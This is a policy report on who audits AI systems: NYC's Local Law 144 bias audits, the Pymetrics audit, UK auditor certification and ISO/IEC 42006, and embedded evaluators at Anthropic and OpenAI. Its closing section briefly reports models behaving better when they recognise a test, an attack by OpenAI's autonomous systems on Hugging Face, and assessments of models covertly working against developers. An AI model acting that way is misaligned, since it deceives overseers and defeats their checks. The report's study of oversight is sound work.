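*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) argues that an AI auditor built on the same model as the system it examines is likely to have the same blind spots. An auditor and a re-checker whose AI tools rely on the same model would also be likely to share blind spots. If each misses a fault with probability *p* and their misses have correlation *ρ*, both miss it with probability *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). When *p* is 10%, both miss the fault 1% of the time if their misses are independent and 5.5% of the time if the correlation is 0.5.

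Paying auditors from a central pool would help most where they have few clients. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that other fields treat an auditor's independence as doubtful once a single client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. An auditor with five equal clients gets 20% of its fees from each, and would need at least seven such clients to fall below 15%. If the money came from a pool, no client could threaten to take its fees elsewhere.

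Setting the fee for AI audits would be harder than in Gujarat, where audits were fairly similar. A flat fee would encourage auditors to rush complicated systems, so the pool would need rates that vary by type of system, or hourly pay with a check on the hours. Even where the AI Act has the Commission choose the notified body, the company still pays that body directly.

*Outsider Oversight* (2022) argues for having a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors, or a central fund pay them. It also proposes an oversight board that could discipline auditors and stop them from selling other services to the companies they audit.

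### The cost in expertise and speed

The main objection to random assignment is that it ignores what a provider knows about which auditors understand its product. South Korea's experience gives this objection some support. In 2019, after an accounting scandal at a shipbuilder, the country introduced a system in which companies choose their auditor for six years and the regulator then assigns one for three. A panelist in a discussion published in The Asia Business Daily's *Conflicts Arise Over Periodic Auditor Appointment System* complained that a new auditor needs one to two years to get to know a large company.

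The average audit fee for listed companies also rose, from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million in 2021, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Firms' Divergent Views*. Assignment cannot explain the whole increase, because other reforms at about the same time introduced standard audit hours and audits of internal accounting controls.

Researchers disagree about what Korea's spending on the reforms achieved. The Asia Business Daily's *Dimmed Accounting Reform* reports that a study for the financial regulator found no clear improvement in audit quality from the reforms as a whole. Kim and Kim's *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?* looked only at the assignment of auditors and found that it was associated with better reporting, judged mainly by whether companies artificially smoothed their profits.

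The factory inspections suggest that familiarity also has drawbacks, since returning auditors reported fewer violations. In small Italian towns, most of the improvement came from auditors who were new to municipal work but had as much general accounting experience as the previous ones. Vannutelli also found larger gains with more expert auditors, so choosing auditors at random without regard to skill would lose part of the benefit.

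An authority could therefore restrict the draw to bodies designated for the type of system being audited. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), which compares nine American audit regimes, suggests going further and appointing auditors from a pool according to their expertise. That would make better use of scarce specialists, but it would give the officials choosing them some of the discretion that Gujarat's software removed.

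Longer assignments would also help. Duflo and colleagues suggest them for fields where auditors need a long time to learn about a client. For face recognition, an assignment could last as long as the certificate, up to four years, with a new draw at each renewal. The new auditor would need the old one's working papers; otherwise the provider would pay twice for auditors to learn the same things.

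Waiting times depend more on how the authority runs the draw. If one body has a six-month queue and another has an eighteen-month queue, a simple lottery would send half the providers to the slower one. Gujarat avoided this by assigning factories to each audit firm in proportion to its number of certified teams. An AI authority could do the same, but it would have to verify the capacity each body claims. A draw also can't shorten the total queue when there are too few auditors.

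## New York City's compulsory bias audits of hiring tools

New York City has required outside audits of software for screening job applicants since July 2023, when its Local Law 144 took effect. According to Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), the law was the first in the world to make bias audits of commercial algorithms compulsory. Under the AI Act, a company that makes such software will assess its own product.

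### Who commissions the audit

New York City bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. They must also post a summary of the results on their website and tell candidates in advance that they will use the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. These duties fall on the employer or agency that uses the tool. Most employers rent their tools from software vendors, but the city has little power over vendors based elsewhere.

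The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, two shops might rent the same program for ranking CVs. If one interviews whoever ranks highest and the other treats the ranking as one of several equal factors, only the first needs an audit. Each shop decides for itself whether it needs one.

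To count as independent under the rules, an auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, it must not be an employee of the employer or the vendor, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. It may charge a fee for the audit. The client chooses the auditor, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment, and no authority accredits or designates audit firms.

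### Calculating an impact ratio

The auditor calculates the share of applicants from each group that the tool selects. A group's impact ratio is its own selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group.

The auditor does this for men and women, for each racial or ethnic category used in federal employment statistics, and for combinations such as Black women. Suppose a retailer's tool selects applicants for interview as follows.

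| Group | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 300 of 1,000 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Asian | 112 of 400 | 28% | 0.93 |
| Hispanic | 150 of 600 | 25% | 0.83 |
| Black | 120 of 500 | 24% | 0.80 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 2 of 10 | 20% | 0.67 |

American federal agencies have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination that needs a closer look. Local Law 144 does not include this rule of thumb, known as the "four-fifths rule". Under that law, an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.3 can publish the result and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

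The last row of the table has the worst ratio, but it is the least informative because it covers only ten applicants. If the tool had selected one more Pacific Islander, the ratio would have been 1.00, and with one fewer it would have been 0.33. Even if every Pacific Islander had the same 30% chance of selection as a white applicant, the tool would select two or fewer out of ten about 38% of the time.

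The rules therefore let an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. But a percentage is a poor guide to whether a sample is too small. At this retailer, a group just over the threshold would have about 50 applicants, and its ratio would still fall below 0.8 by chance about 14% of the time. At a company with 100,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, enough to give a fairly precise ratio. Wright and colleagues found that auditors omitted 20% of ratios under this rule, mostly those for indigenous groups.

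Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. They worked for Holistic AI, a firm that sells these audits, but an example supports them. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the two groups' shares is 1.00, which indicates no disparity. If the employer interviews only the top 40, made up of 30 men and 10 women, women's selection rate is a third of men's.

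### How pooling can hide a disparity

A single employer may have too few applicants for a meaningful audit, so the rules allow an auditor to pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on such an audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse company | 120 of 200 (60%) | 360 of 800 (45%) | 0.75 |
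| Bank | 160 of 800 (20%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Both together | 280 of 1,000 (28%) | 390 of 1,000 (39%) | 1.39 |

Each employer selects women at three quarters of the rate for men, yet the tool appears to favour women when the figures are pooled, because most of the women applied to the warehouse company, which selects a much larger share of its applicants. Both employers could post the pooled result, which would mislead a woman applying to either. Even without such a reversal, pooling can hide a small employer's disparity among the figures of much larger ones.

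Readers of published audits often cannot tell whose data they are looking at. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116. Several employers had posted identical figures for what seemed to be the same tool, without saying that they shared an analysis. The employers may have pooled their data, but the published documents do not show whether they did.

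If there are too few real applicants, an auditor may use "test data" instead. The rules do not specify how to create it. One audit that Gerchick and colleagues examined used scores from a random number generator, so it could not measure how the tool treats people. About 16% of the audit reports relied on test data.

### What the audit leaves out

The law requires figures only on sex, race and ethnicity. It does not require them on age, disability, pregnancy or religion, although other laws forbid discrimination on those grounds too. In 2023 a tutoring company settled a federal lawsuit over software that allegedly rejected women over 55 and men over 60. A Local Law 144 audit of that software could have shown equal selection rates across sex, race and ethnicity.

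The audit also does not cover validity, or whether the tool picks people who can do the job. A program that chose applicants at random would do very well on impact ratios, given enough applicants, but would be useless to the employer. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an AI interviewer's questions entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for competence in English. If the AI interviewer made this mistake equally often for every group, a bias audit would not reveal it.

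Validity also matters for fairness, because in American discrimination law an employer can often defend a selection method with unequal results by showing that it measures something the job needs. An applicant who sees a ratio of 0.75 cannot tell from the audit whether the employer has such a defence. The applicant also cannot tell whether human recruiters would be fairer, because New York does not require employers to measure their recruiters' bias. Amsterdam, by contrast, measured the bias of its caseworkers.

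Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules also do not specify whether the auditor examines the tool alone or the whole decision process around it. A tool might select men and women at the same rate while a recruiter who reads its scores does not.

### How many employers published audits

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University look for audits on the websites of 391 employers. The students searched as job applicants would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. After checking the results and contacting employers, the researchers counted 18 that had posted an audit and 13 that had posted a notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

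These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used a hiring tool, and others may have decided theirs fell outside the law's definition. The researchers called this situation "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that fail to. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and one said it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs.

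The published results looked good, with only 9 of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8, but employers with bad results had a reason not to publish them. The largest fine for a single continuing violation is $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. Several auditors said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool in New York.

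In the later collection, Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. This is closer to the earlier result than it seems, because the earlier figure is a share of ratios and this one is a share of audits. A full audit contains up to 23 ratios. If 2.3% of ratios were below 0.8 and these were spread at random, about 42% of audits would have at least one.

Missing data make the results harder to trust. Applicants often do not state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants. Suppose 300 more people applied to the invented retailer without stating their race, and 100 of them were Black. If the tool selected none of those 100, the true selection rate for Black applicants would be 120 of 600, or 20%, and the ratio would fall from 0.80 to 0.67.

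Gerchick and colleagues repeated this calculation for the real audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing. Under the extreme assumption that all the missing applicants belonged to whichever group was being measured, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they instead spread the missing applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure was 28%.

The law's yearly deadline seems to have had a limited effect too. The researchers could find 2024 successors to only 13 of 25 audit reports from 2023. Some employers had replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, so only someone who had saved a copy of the old report could compare the two years.

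### What the auditors said

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024 for *Auditing Work* (2024). Most liked the law's aim but thought the law worked poorly. Getting data was a common problem. The employer is legally responsible for the audit, but the vendor usually holds the records and may refuse to share them, citing trade secrets or a confidentiality agreement. One auditor described the vendor as the only real adversary in the process.

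Some clients had never recorded their applicants' sex or ethnicity, and a few thought this made bias impossible. The rules prohibit auditors from guessing these details, but interviewees said some auditors inferred them from applicants' names. One client with no data on gender assumed half of its applicants were women, because about half of the population is. An impact ratio calculated from such data could hide a large disparity or show one that does not exist.

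Auditors also have a lot of freedom in choosing which records to analyse. One auditor told interviewers that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditor added that their own firm would never do this, but the published summary would not show whether a firm had.

The interviewees disagreed about what an auditor's job was. Some only calculated the ratios, while others also advised clients on how to improve them, helped them prepare for the audit, or certified audits by other firms. Two thought that an auditor should never give advice, but another argued that working closely with clients improved their data and therefore the audit. In a few early audits, the employer had a different department do the work, on the theory that this was independent enough. That seems plainly wrong, because the city's rules exclude anyone employed by the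 company during the audit.

Auditors told Groves and colleagues that the law had led some companies to document their tools for the first time and to let more staff discuss how the company used AI. It is unknown whether the law has reduced discrimination, because nobody has reliable figures for the tools whose audit results employers never published.

### The Comptroller's audit of the city

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In June 2025, Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga told the City Council that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the task. She described an "education-first approach" and said that the department had received few complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

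The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and where the employers had posted the results.

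The Comptroller did not prove that all 17 were violations, but the gap is too large for close calls to explain. The department had not used its own written procedure for such reviews or asked the city's technology office for help. Researchers had also already identified the 32 companies as having published audits. Employers that needed an audit and never got one were not in the sample, so the count probably misses the most serious violations.

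The department relied mainly on complaints, which were hard to make. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's telephone hotline, 75% of their calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that the department received two complaints in the whole period. A better hotline would have had a limited effect, since rejected applicants rarely know that a tool was involved.

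The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It promised to route complaints properly, check whether employers renew their audits each year, consult the technology office and ask employers for demonstrations of their tools. But it declined to find out why complaints were so rare, to set up a way of looking for violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the 17 violations the Comptroller had found. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread violations. The claim about evidence is weak because the department had hardly looked for violations.

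The department has had a more assertive leader since early 2026, when Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor has increased the department's budget and staff, and that the department has a new division for research and data analysis. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws.

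New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. A bill introduced in May 2026 would create an office of AI oversight inside the department to receive complaints and recommend enforcement. Neither measure would close the main gaps in the law, and employers would still decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any tool that reduces applicants' data to a score or ranking, however the employer uses it, and collecting all audits in one public place. An inspector could then check a list of tools for missing audits.

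### The Pymetrics audit

Before the law took effect, the vendor Pymetrics had volunteered for an audit that went deeper in some ways. The company sold employers short computer games that measure traits such as attention and willingness to take risks. For each client, it had successful employees play the games, then trained a model to find applicants who played similarly. It tested each model against the four-fifths rule before the client used it.

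Pymetrics paid researchers at Northeastern University, led by the computer scientist Christo Wilson, to check this process. The researchers had access to the source code and published their results in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021). They examined whether the company's fairness test worked as described, whether the models used race or sex directly, and whether someone could get a biased model past the test, by accident or on purpose. They concluded that the test worked as described.

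Some people doubted this conclusion because Pymetrics had paid the researchers. A harsh report could cost the researchers future funding and discourage other companies from volunteering. Pymetrics employees also co-wrote the paper that reported the company's good result.

The researchers disclosed the payment, which did not depend on their findings, and kept the right to publish an unfavourable result. These safeguards work well against the most obvious danger, that a client buys an audit and then withholds the results, as some New York employers apparently did. They are less effective against the influence that hopes of future funding could have on the researchers.

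The agreed scope is a more serious limitation. Pymetrics and the researchers settled the questions in advance, so neither side could drop one if the answer was embarrassing, but this also let the company keep questions out. The audit did not establish whether playing a game well predicts doing a job well, or whether the games put people with disabilities at a disadvantage. The researchers also accepted the four-fifths rule as the standard of fairness. Even if they were completely honest, an employer could have thought they had approved the whole product.

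Under Local Law 144, New York City sets the audit questions, which removes the conflict of interest that arises when a company chooses its own. The city's list is short, however, and an auditor can complete it without seeing any code.

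## The United Kingdom's plan to certify AI auditors

New York's rules on who may carry out a bias audit cover independence but not skill. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) addresses competence. It proposes ways to raise the standard of the people and firms that carry out audits, but does not make audits compulsory. In the UK, "AI assurance" means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy. It includes audits as well as services such as risk assessment.

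### A trade without agreed qualifications

Concern about who audits AI is older than the British plan. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a 2022 paper by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, was an early attempt to map the field. They catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations, received 152 answers to an anonymous survey and interviewed ten leading figures. Their recommendations included formal evaluation of auditors and possibly accreditation. The survey predates New York's law and the AI Act, so it describes the field when there were few legal duties to work with.

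By 2024 the UK market for AI assurance was worth about £1 billion a year and employed an estimated 12,500 people, according to the roadmap. The number of firms is less clear, because the roadmap cites over 524 companies in one place and 161 UK-based assurance firms in another without explaining the difference. Independent auditors and other third-party providers make up a fairly small part of the market.

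Customers have trouble telling good AI assurance providers from bad ones. Certificates in AI assurance existed in September 2025, but the government found their quality hard to judge, and none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum report which found that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm, though this is only indirect evidence about the people using the tools.

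Even a skilled auditor needs information from the client. Some firms withhold it to protect trade secrets, and others don't know what an auditor needs. Some may never have written it down. Verma and colleagues report that AI developers often regard documentation as optional and too slow for their industry. An auditor who reviews only a company's procedures may need little beyond its documents, while one who tests a model may need the training data, the algorithm and its parameters.

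More recent evidence about auditors' skills comes mostly from employers and trade bodies. Providers told the government that they struggle to hire people with the full range of skills. In June 2026, techUK, the technology industry's association, complained in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that the field had no agreed competency framework, no clear career paths and no professional body to uphold standards. This evidence does not measure how often auditors miss faults.

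### Three ways to vouch for an auditor

The government compared three options.

| Option | What gets approved | Main drawback, according to the government |
|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | A person | Depends on training and agreed skills that do not fully exist yet |
| Process certification | A method, such as a firm's procedure for bias audits | Slow and expensive, while best practice is still changing |
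| Accreditation | A firm | Few suitable standards, and firms offer very different services |

The UK government made certifying professionals its near-term priority, mainly because it thought the market was not mature enough for the other two options. It expects certified staff to help firms show their competence and win customers, but it thought a regulated profession with its own authority, like dentistry or law, would be premature. The plan therefore starts with a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills required, and a list of the information that different kinds of audit need. A certificate or register would come later, possibly starting with AI auditors because auditing is more mature than the rest of the field.

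An auditor can take a personal certificate to a new employer or use it to start a small firm, a practical advantage that the roadmap does not mention. The weakness of certifying individuals is that one person can rarely do a whole audit.

### A team for one audit

Suppose the maker of the exam-marking software from the start of this report hires auditors. The software grades essays from 1 to 9, and the company says the software came within one grade of the teacher's mark on 95% of 4,000 essays. A good audit team might include five people.

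| Team member | What they do | What they might find |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning tester | Adds a paragraph of fluent nonsense to 200 essays and marks them again | Longer essays get higher grades, whatever they say |
| Statistician | Compares the 95% with what a trivial program would achieve | The result is less impressive than it looks |
| Former examiner | Checks how teachers set the original marks | One tired teacher marked each essay, with no second opinion |
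| Lawyer | Identifies which pupils the law protects and how | The company never tested essays by pupils with dyslexia |
| Lead auditor | Asks for records of every test, including unreported ones | The company tested six versions and published the best result |

The statistician compares the program with one that gives every essay a 5. If 80% of the essays deserve a grade of 4, 5 or 6, that simpler program would be within one grade 80% of the time without reading any of them. A real program could improve on this by at most 20 percentage points, and this one, at 95%, improves on it by 15. If two teachers come within one grade of each other on 98% of essays, they improve on it by 18, and the program misses by more than one grade two and a half times as often as a second teacher would (5% compared with 2%).

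An audit team's independence would not make up for the lack of a statistician. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* warns that a badly designed audit provides only "well-attested irrelevance", even if it has a high grade for independence.

ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems*, an article from a professional body for accountants, also notes that one person does not naturally have all these skills. The Alan Turing Institute's study for the roadmap found that every AI auditor needs to understand risks, law, ethics and the relevant sector, and must be able to judge a system's wider effects on society. Those who audit governance need more leadership and strategy skills, and those who test systems need deeper technical knowledge. Firms mostly train auditors themselves because outside courses are expensive or of little practical use, and newcomers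 have no clear route into the job.

A certificate for individuals would therefore need specialisms, as the UK Cyber Security Council has for its profession. Otherwise a school might see that a certified auditor had approved the software without realising that nobody on the audit team knew how examiners mark essays.

### ISO/IEC 42006

ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard that ISO (2025) published in July 2025, deals with this problem by setting requirements for whole teams as well as individuals. It applies to organisations that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, and adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers certifiers of all kinds of management system. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* explains how the three standards work together in accreditation.

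| Who checks | What they check | Against what |
|---|---|---|
| UKAS | The certifier | ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 |
| The certifier | How a company manages its AI | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| The company | Its own AI systems | Its own policies and procedures |

NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, reproduces the clauses that certifiers have to meet. Each auditor must have:

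- education or training equivalent to a university level
- four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI
- 24 hours of training that includes audits of AI management systems
- at least ten days of auditing, or three audits of management systems, in the past five years.

A team leader also needs to have taken part in every stage of at least three audits under an experienced AI auditor. Because few such auditors existed when the standard came out, information security audits can count instead until the end of 2027, two years after the year of publication.

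Together, the team members must understand machine learning, software development, data quality, bias and risk assessment. Each must also know the client's line of business. Auditors of the exam software would therefore have some of the former examiner's knowledge, though perhaps not as much as someone gains from marking essays for 20 years.

It is uncertain how well such requirements predict good audits. If AI audits resemble the factory inspections that Short and colleagues studied, the 24 hours of training may matter more than the university education.

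To prevent conflicts of interest, the standard bars certifiers from advising their clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, from carrying out clients' internal audits, and from outsourcing the certification audit. Before the audit, the client must disclose whether it will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier cannot do an adequate audit without that material, the audit cannot go ahead.

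But a certifier does not have to test any AI system. Its auditors must gather evidence by interviewing people, observing them at work, and reading documents and records. They may also use other methods, such as running the software. The main audit checks whether the company's management system works and whether the company follows its own policies. If the exam-software company's testing policy doesn't cover essays padded with nonsense, the company could be certified even if its program rewards them.

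The certificate must state that it does not authorise the company to label its products, and the company may not imply that the certifier has approved them. A head teacher who sees "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" in a brochure could easily think the certifier has approved the products.

### Progress by late 2026

Accreditation came sooner than the roadmap's order of priorities would suggest. UKAS granted its first accreditation for certifying AI management systems to BSI, which announced it in November 2025, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025). ISOQAR, another British certifier, had followed by March 2026, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026). UKAS has since ended its pilot and now handles applications as routine work.

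In August 2026 UKAS also accredited PECB, a company that certifies individuals, to issue certificates to lead auditors and to people who set up AI management systems. PECB (2026) calls itself the first in the world with this UKAS accreditation. This closes one of the gaps identified in the roadmap, which had found no such certificate a year earlier. PECB's announcement refers to people "implementing and auditing AI systems", which is too broad. The certificates are for ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the management of AI, so they would be of little use to the machine learning tester on the exam-software team.

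Work on the wider profession started in June 2026, when the government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium for an initial year. BCS, a professional body for IT, leads the group. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists the other core members, including UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. The institute's Lara Groves, who led the interviews with New York's auditors, expects the consortium to give practitioners "much-needed professional support".

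BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* sets out the first-year tasks, which include the skills framework, the code of ethics with a process for registering people who follow it, and requirements on access to information. The consortium will also recommend whether the profession should eventually use certification or registration. These should be ready by about mid-2027. In *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, dated 30 November 2026, Buckley (2026) of techUK described the work as under way and reported that the National Physical Laboratory had launched a Centre for AI Measurement. Better measurement would help auditors whatever certificate they hold, because even skilled auditors need reliable ways to measure what a system does.

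Several members have an interest in the outcome. BCS had called for registration before the government chose this route, and BSI sells certification. BCS can cite public support. According to the Engineering Council, 82% of respondents to a survey that BCS commissioned or ran wanted registration for IT professionals in high-impact AI roles. The survey did not test whether registered professionals do better work.

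### An oversight board and access for outsiders

A certificate is little evidence of how well an auditor works after getting it. Under a voluntary code, an auditor removed from the register could also keep selling audits. These two problems are the main argument for an oversight board with the power to discipline auditors, which Raji and colleagues proposed in *Outsider Oversight*. American accounting has had such a board since 2002, when Congress created one after the Enron scandal to inspect audits of listed companies and punish auditors for bad ones.

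An AI board could repeat part of each audit, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. For the exam software, it could mark another 200 padded essays and compare the results with the auditors' report. Over time, it would learn which auditors miss faults and whether the certified ones miss fewer, which nobody knows yet. It could then base qualifications on that evidence instead of years of experience.

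The board would need skilled staff, however, and would have to recruit them from the same small pool as the audit firms. Without them, it could end up like New York's enforcement department, which had legal powers but little expertise in AI.

Raji and colleagues also favour protected access for researchers whom the company has not hired. These researchers can ask about things the company would prefer not to have examined, whereas a hired auditor normally answers questions agreed with the client. Cornell's students could count missing audits in New York because employers' websites are public, but they could not test the hiring tools. Amsterdam's model received unusually close examination because journalists could use public records law, which would not normally give them access to a private company's files.

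Companies object that access could expose personal data or trade secrets, or help someone attack the system. These risks justify vetting researchers and limiting what they can copy more than they justify refusing all access. The roadmap describes a pilot in which the UK's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined built secure environments for evaluating AI. Researchers could use similar environments to run tests without taking away the model or the data. However, the roadmap proposes such tools only for assurance providers, and the consortium's work on access also concerns those providers.

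### Is it too early?

When the government rejected process certification for now, it made many of the arguments against early certification. It warned that certifying a method could suggest a consensus that does not exist and make the method harder to update. New York already has this problem with its rule on median scores, which auditors must follow even where it hides a disparity. If auditors had to pass an exam, they could also keep learning a poor method for years.

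Cost is the other worry. The roadmap cites a 2021 survey on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. Approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out because of the price. If certifying an audit process cost £40,000 a year, a firm would need to add £200 to the price of each audit if it sold 200 a year, or £4,000 if it sold ten.

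But doing without certificates may favour large firms too, because customers who cannot judge an audit are likely to choose a famous name. Shared tools could also lower the cost of entry. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point to Inspect, the AI Security Institute's free software for testing models, which new firms can use instead of building their own. They want the institute to help set requirements for auditors of critical infrastructure, and UKAS to certify the firms that meet them. This would bring back approval of firms where mistakes could do the most damage, but the institute would need a wider mandate.

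The risk of locking in immature methods depends on what the certificate covers. Requirements to keep complete records, calculate a margin of error and declare conflicts of interest will not go out of date soon. For the rest, an exam could test results instead of prescribing a method. Candidates would get a system with 20 hidden faults and have to find at least 14, using any method they liked. If the chances of finding each fault are independent, a candidate with an 80% chance of finding each one would pass about 91% of the time, and a candidate with a 50% chance would pass about 6% of the time. With only ten faults and a pass mark of seven, the weaker candidate would pass about 17% of the time. The examiners would have to keep inventing new faults, or candidates would soon learn to look only for the old ones.

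## Outside evaluators at frontier AI companies

The outside evaluators of frontier models, the most capable AI models, are mostly small research organisations that usually get access through an agreement with the developer. No notified body examines the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude before release. The AI Act does not class a general-purpose model as a high-risk system in itself, because such a model has no single purpose that Annex III could list.

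OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside groups tested whether the model could deceive people, help plan laboratory work or carry out cyberattacks. Such tests often took place shortly before release, on a nearly finished model.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testing usually comes too late. Companies use new models internally, often long before the public can, so a model could do harm before an outsider has seen it. Much of the risk also depends on the company's own controls, such as whether it monitors every internal use. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Apollo's main example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development than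 outsiders usually test.

In September 2026, after details of that attack emerged, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised the same. These "embedded" evaluators work inside the company but belong to another organisation.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic was the first of the two to start. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive this access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) puts their number at six. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have desks and company equipment, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams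 do. This should leave METR fairly free to follow up questions without negotiating for each document.

METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions of sensitive information in categories fixed in advance, but it also decides whether a passage falls into one of them.

The terms had been weaker a few months earlier. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's case that its models would not act dangerously against the company's intentions. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments.

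METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, went much deeper than the previous assessment but showed readers less of the evidence. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

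An evaluator who sees a company's research plans and internal data can reach a better-founded conclusion than one who reads only a summary written by the company. But the company needs to keep more of that evidence confidential, so the public has to take more of the conclusion on trust.

Anthropic's stated principle is that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Several AI companies have given METR access to their models and free tokens to use them. METR also reported raising about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. An organisation with that much funding could afford to lose a client, though it would still lose access to that company's models.

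### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four organisations. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describes the scope of each one's work.

| Organisation | What it assesses | What it can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and intermediate versions, training data, test results, monitoring systems and some staff |
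| METR | Misaligned behaviour (acting against the developer's intentions) in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Versions of the model from that run, its outputs in training and tests, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
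| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | The model's internal workings, analysed with Goodfire's software |

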